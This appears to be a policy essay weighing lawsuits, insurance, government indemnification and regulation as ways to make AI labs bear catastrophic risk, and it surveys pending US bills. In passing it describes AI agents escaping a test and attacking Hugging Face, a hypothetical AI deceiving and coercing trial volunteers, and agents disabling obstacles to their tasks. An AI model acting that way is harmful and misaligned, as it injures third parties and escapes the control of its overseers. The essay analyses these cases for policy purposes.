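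Some disasters would cost far more. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, including deaths, illness and lost output. An engineered pathogen could be worse. Noema considers an AI system that kills a million people. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, which would put the loss at $10 trillion, almost seven times what Anthropic is worth.

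Victims would collect less than shareholders lost. A lab's share price depends on the profits investors expect in later years. After a disaster, its customers might leave and governments might switch off its models, so most of the $1.5 trillion could disappear before the first trial. Liability therefore adds less deterrence than that figure suggests, because shareholders would lose much of the money even if the lab were immune.

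Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, a number invented for this example, of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the lab can't lose more than it is worth, so it expects to lose only $150 million a year and ignores the other 85% of the expected harm. It would therefore refuse to spend $400 million a year on better containment that removed the risk, even though the public should want it to.

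Extinction would leave no plaintiffs, judges or shareholders. It would also kill the people who run the labs, and the threat of damages could add little to their motive to avoid that. So far, that motive has not stopped them from developing AI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic is still building more powerful models.

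### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. He would therefore have courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a lab risked such a disaster, so that the lab is charged for the risk while it can still pay.

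On AXRP, he gave the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The company can afford to compensate them for their injuries. But it did not know the harm would be this limited, and a more capable system with the same disregard for people might have done something far worse.

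Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is for companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. In the invented case, the lab ignores $850 million of expected harm a year. If it also has a 5% chance each year of a smaller accident that reveals the danger, it has to pay an extra $17 billion ($850 million ÷ 0.05) for each such accident. If the accident were the warehouse fire, the lab would owe $10 million in compensation and 1,700 times as much in punitive damages.

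American courts would probably not allow that. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, which would limit the lab's punitive damages for the fire to about $90 million. In 2007 it added that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case. One precedent does help Weil, a 1993 case in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, whereas Weil would allow punitive damages even if nobody at the lab had been malicious or reckless.

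A lab might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. It could add a fixed rule that its agents never touch fire alarms, cutting the chance of a fire from 5% to 1%. Its expected punitive damages would fall by $680 million a year, while the chance of a $10 trillion disaster stayed the same. Weil concedes this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the award depend heavily on how far precautions against the small harm also reduce the risk of the catastrophic one. A fire caused by an agent that disables whatever interferes with its task would then lead to a much larger award than one caused by a quirk about alarms.

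Courts would struggle to tell these two fires apart. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely, and suspects that labs would see good lawyers as a safer investment than good precautions. Smaller accidents that reveal the larger danger may also be rare.

The scheme also works only if an injured party sues. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of warning Weil has in mind, because the agents escaped a test and attacked an outside company to reach their goal. Yet Hugging Face said it would not sue for now, and its losses were mostly of a kind that negligence law seldom covers. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attacks. But the state would have to prove its own grounds for penalties. Weil's idea is most useful for accidents that physically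 injure people and plainly result from a model's pursuit of the wrong goal.

### Strict liability does not create money

Weil would also make labs strictly liable by treating the training and release of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would write that rule into law for frontier developers. It covers harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Illinois's SB 3444 uses similar thresholds, but to end a lab's liability rather than make it stricter. The model bill also adds up the harm from a developer's accidents over 12 months, so ten accidents that each killed ten people would qualify.

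All the developers that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable. If a small company retrained a large lab's model and caused a disaster, victims could collect all their damages from the large lab. A developer that published its weights would remain strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, which might persuade some developers not to publish.

None of this can make the lab lose more than the $1.5 trillion it has. In the invented case, it would still refuse to spend $400 million on containment. Negligence law offers an extra reward for meeting its standard, but that reward is worth only $150 million a year to the lab, too little to change its decision. Joint liability helps more because it adds other companies' assets to the amount at stake.

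### What insurers will and will not cover

Lawmakers could require labs to buy insurance, so that labs pay part of the cost of an accident before it happens. An insurer can charge a careless lab more or insist on an inspection, as Trout hopes. Weil's current proposal would also make insurance compulsory, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

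Insurers, however, have been moving to cover less AI risk in their ordinary policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

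If the warehouse company's liability policy has one of these exclusions for harm from AI, the company may have much less than $3 million to pay the furniture maker. Her claim against the lab then matters more, and so does any law that takes that claim away.

Insurers have also begun to sell policies written for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched one that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. Insurers took a similar approach to data breaches in the 2010s, excluding them from many general policies while building a separate market for cyber insurance. An exclusion may therefore mean only that an insurer wants to charge separately for the risk.

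The insurance available to AI companies is small compared with the losses a catastrophe could cause. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

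*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies criteria to AI that insurers have long used for other risks. Losses should be random, and the insurer should be able to estimate them and limit the largest. Customers should not know far more about the risk than the insurer, and they must be able to afford the premium. The risk of a chatbot misquoting prices meets these criteria fairly well, since such errors are frequent and the losses are limited. The risk of a model escaping its developer's control fails most of them, since there are no past losses to study and the lab knows more about the danger than any insurer.

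Even a willing insurer would price only the part of the risk it covers. In the invented case, a $1 billion policy would have expected claims of $100,000 a year, while the expected harm would be $1 billion a year. Insurers would charge more than $100,000 for such an uncertain risk, but they would still have little reason to care whether the disaster cost $2 billion or $10 trillion. Compulsory insurance can improve how companies handle accidents up to the size of the policy, and the inspections it brings might catch some faults that could have led to larger accidents.

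### The government as insurer of last resort

For losses beyond private insurance, Trout proposes a compulsory government programme. A developer whose model exceeded a computing-power threshold would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would promise to cover the damages. In the invented example, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion a year, so the lab would spend $400 million on containment to avoid it.

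Existing precedents do a poor job of rewarding safety. When the government indemnified nuclear plants, it charged each plant a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output, so an owner could not lower the fee by running the plant more carefully. Trout wants fees that fall when experts think the risk has fallen.

Trout would find the price by surveying experts, including the labs' own staff. Each expert estimates the chance of a particular disaster and predicts how the others will answer. The government pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of the experts choose "1 in 10,000" and the group had expected only 15% to do so, that answer earns a bonus. This method is called the Bayesian Truth Serum. In theory, each expert expects to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as enough of the others do too. A lab would still want to understate the danger to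 reduce its own fee, so Trout would consider ignoring its answer when setting that fee. He would also fine collusion and recruit mostly independent experts.

The method can reward honesty, but it can't set the right fee when nobody knows the risk. If the chance of the $10 trillion disaster could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the correct fee could be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion. The lower fee would be too small to pay for the containment, while the higher one might stop a useful project.

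Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, adding public money to projects that several labs support. Under the formula he favours, a project that received $4 million from one lab would get no public money, but a project that received $1 million from each of four labs would get $12 million. The formula is meant to direct money to research that benefits the whole industry, though labs could exploit it by agreeing to fund one another's projects.

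*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can make the public bear the losses while companies keep the profits. It finds that few scholars favour schemes that the state underwrites entirely, unless the government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. Bessent made a similar objection when he refused to let the government take over the labs' responsibility.

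Trout replies that the government already carries the risk. After a disaster, it would almost certainly help the victims and might rescue a lab that the economy depended on, without having charged anyone beforehand. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that a promise made in advance would let the government demand better security and more openness in return. This is persuasive only if the government charges for the risk. Free or cheap indemnification would be worse than doing nothing, because the lab would no longer fear losing even its own $1.5 trillion to lawsuits.

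Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay damages for extinction either. Their promise to pay would then be worthless, but the fee could still deter labs because they pay it before any catastrophe. The programme would in that case be a tax, and its value would depend on how good the risk estimates are.

### When lawsuits work better than rules, and when they don't

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell set out four conditions for choosing between lawsuits and safety regulation. Lawsuits work better when companies know more than officials about the risks and the cost of precautions, because the threat of damages gives companies a reason to use that knowledge. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm, or would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. The cost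 of running each system, the fourth condition, usually favours lawsuits because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while inspectors have to check everyone.

| Shavell's condition | Everyday harm, such as the warehouse fire | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The lab and its customer, which favours lawsuits | The lab, but perhaps not enough to prevent it |
| Can the company pay? | Yes, for a leading lab | Only up to the value of the lab |
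| Would it face a lawsuit? | Usually, if somebody is injured; less often for small or purely financial losses | Doubtful for a pathogen that is hard to trace, and impossible after extinction |
| Which system costs less to run? | Lawsuits, because AI has too many uses to inspect them all | Regulation is cheap compared with the harm, because there are few frontier labs |

Most of the conditions favour lawsuits for everyday harm. No official could write a rule for every warehouse, hospital and sales department that uses an AI agent. Regulation is more useful for exceptions such as a fault that costs a million customers $5 each, which is too little for any of them to sue over.

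For catastrophes, the second and third conditions strongly favour regulation. So does the fourth, because the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, few enough for the government to assess directly. The main argument for relying on lawsuits instead is that the labs know more than regulators. But Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do. If so, part of what the labs know better than regulators is where their own understanding falls short. Regulators can narrow the gap by demanding access to the labs' tests, as several current proposals would.

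Regulators also have limits. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that how well a requirement to assess every new model works depends on whether the agency can keep up with releases. An understaffed agency would approve models it had barely examined, and then the threat of a lawsuit might be the only pressure on the lab.

Shavell also opposed a full defence for companies that obey the rules, since it would discourage them from doing more than the rules require. But he thought breaking a rule shouldn't automatically make a company negligent, because some rules don't suit every company.

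### Lawsuits alone, both together, or one in exchange for the other

Liability, which Bessent prefers, is well suited to the accidents that have happened so far. In November 2026, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* found no incident in the leading labs' recent disclosures that had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Lawsuits can deter accidents of this size, and much larger ones, without Congress having to predict them or create an agency.

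Weil (2024) goes further than most of Bessent's allies. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, he rejects the view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. He argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, that labs impose risks on other people without paying for them. But his argument depends on strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near misses. Bessent proposed none of these and defended only existing law, which does much less about catastrophes. Ramakrishnan, who worries that lawsuits discourage labs from investigating dangers, calls relying on liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse.

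Amodei would keep ordinary liability and add regulation. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government stop a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of doing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. In the invented case, a regulator could require the $400 million of containment, and lawsuits would still cover whatever the regulator had overlooked. The main objection is that a lab would pay for compliance and still face juries, but that burden seems reasonable for risks this large.

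Supporters of a safe harbour would give up some liability in exchange for better precautions. They have a fair point about the largest disasters, which liability does little to deter anyway. The White House's AI task force has backed a small version of this trade, urging agencies to limit regulatory penalties for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This could get warnings to officials sooner without ending anyone's right to sue.

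But an optional safe harbour is a weak way to prevent catastrophes. In the invented case, protection from lawsuits over the disaster is worth at most $150 million a year to the lab, so the lab would not spend $400 million on containment to earn it. Regulation that applies to every lab can require that spending even when it exceeds the value of the protection. SB 3444 also set the threshold for its shield too low, at $1 billion of property damage. It would have removed ordinary negligence claims over losses from $1 billion to $1.5 trillion, where the threat of lawsuits still gives a lab of Anthropic's size a strong financial reason to prevent the harm.

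### Bills that would make labs easier to sue

State legislators largely moved away from liability after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and the main state bills on frontier AI turned to transparency instead (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). One exception was Rhode Island's S 358, introduced in 2025. It would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model, but it did not become law. The Future of Life Institute's proposals are still templates for legislators to adopt. They include a second model bill, which would treat a frontier developer as a product manufacturer and make the companies that supply and use a harmful AI model jointly liable.

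Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. A plaintiff claiming defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible. Under the bill, the furniture maker could sue the lab in federal court without arguing about whether software is a product. The warehouse company could ask the judge to dismiss it from the case, because the lab is available and able to pay.

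Leake & Andersson explain that if the developer were insolvent, the deployer might be liable in its place. That gives businesses a reason to buy models from labs that can pay for accidents, but it would not help much after a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt a trillion-dollar lab. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law. Victims might welcome this, but it cannot deter conduct that has already happened.

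Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, covers more kinds of loss. It would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for financial and reputational harm as well as injuries and property damage, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). This wider coverage could make a claim by Hugging Face less doubtful. A developer and a deployer that both contributed to the harm would be jointly liable, and a victim would not have to describe a safer design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable".

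The July break-in led to narrower proposals. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). A developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards. Under current hacking law, it is difficult to prove that OpenAI's staff intended the intrusion, and the bill would avoid that problem. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

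As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act draft combines regulation with liability for models' unintended actions against third parties. Depending on the final wording, this liability could cover both the warehouse fire and the Hugging Face break-in without proof of carelessness. It might not cover a model that did exactly what a terrorist asked, since the model's action would arguably be intended. The draft would also put government evaluators inside the labs and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. These measures are more likely than liability to prevent a disaster whose damages no company could pay. But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after enactment, in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

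| Proposal | What it would change for people suing a lab | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | A federal product liability claim against developers | Introduced in September 2025; not law |
| Blackburn's draft | Negligence and strict liability claims, including for financial harm | Released in March 2026 as a discussion draft; not law |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability for failing to install reasonable safeguards against hacking | Announced in autumn 2026; not law |
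| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits by third parties | Draft released in October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill | Strict liability for catastrophes | Model bill for states |

New federal proposals differ on whether to override state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act would instead set a minimum that states could exceed, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

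Sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so a liability bill that Trump opposed would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. California may act first, since its legislature returns on 7 December to consider the governor's recommendations, which include emergency shutdown orders and limits on how much computing power labs may use for AI research done by AI.
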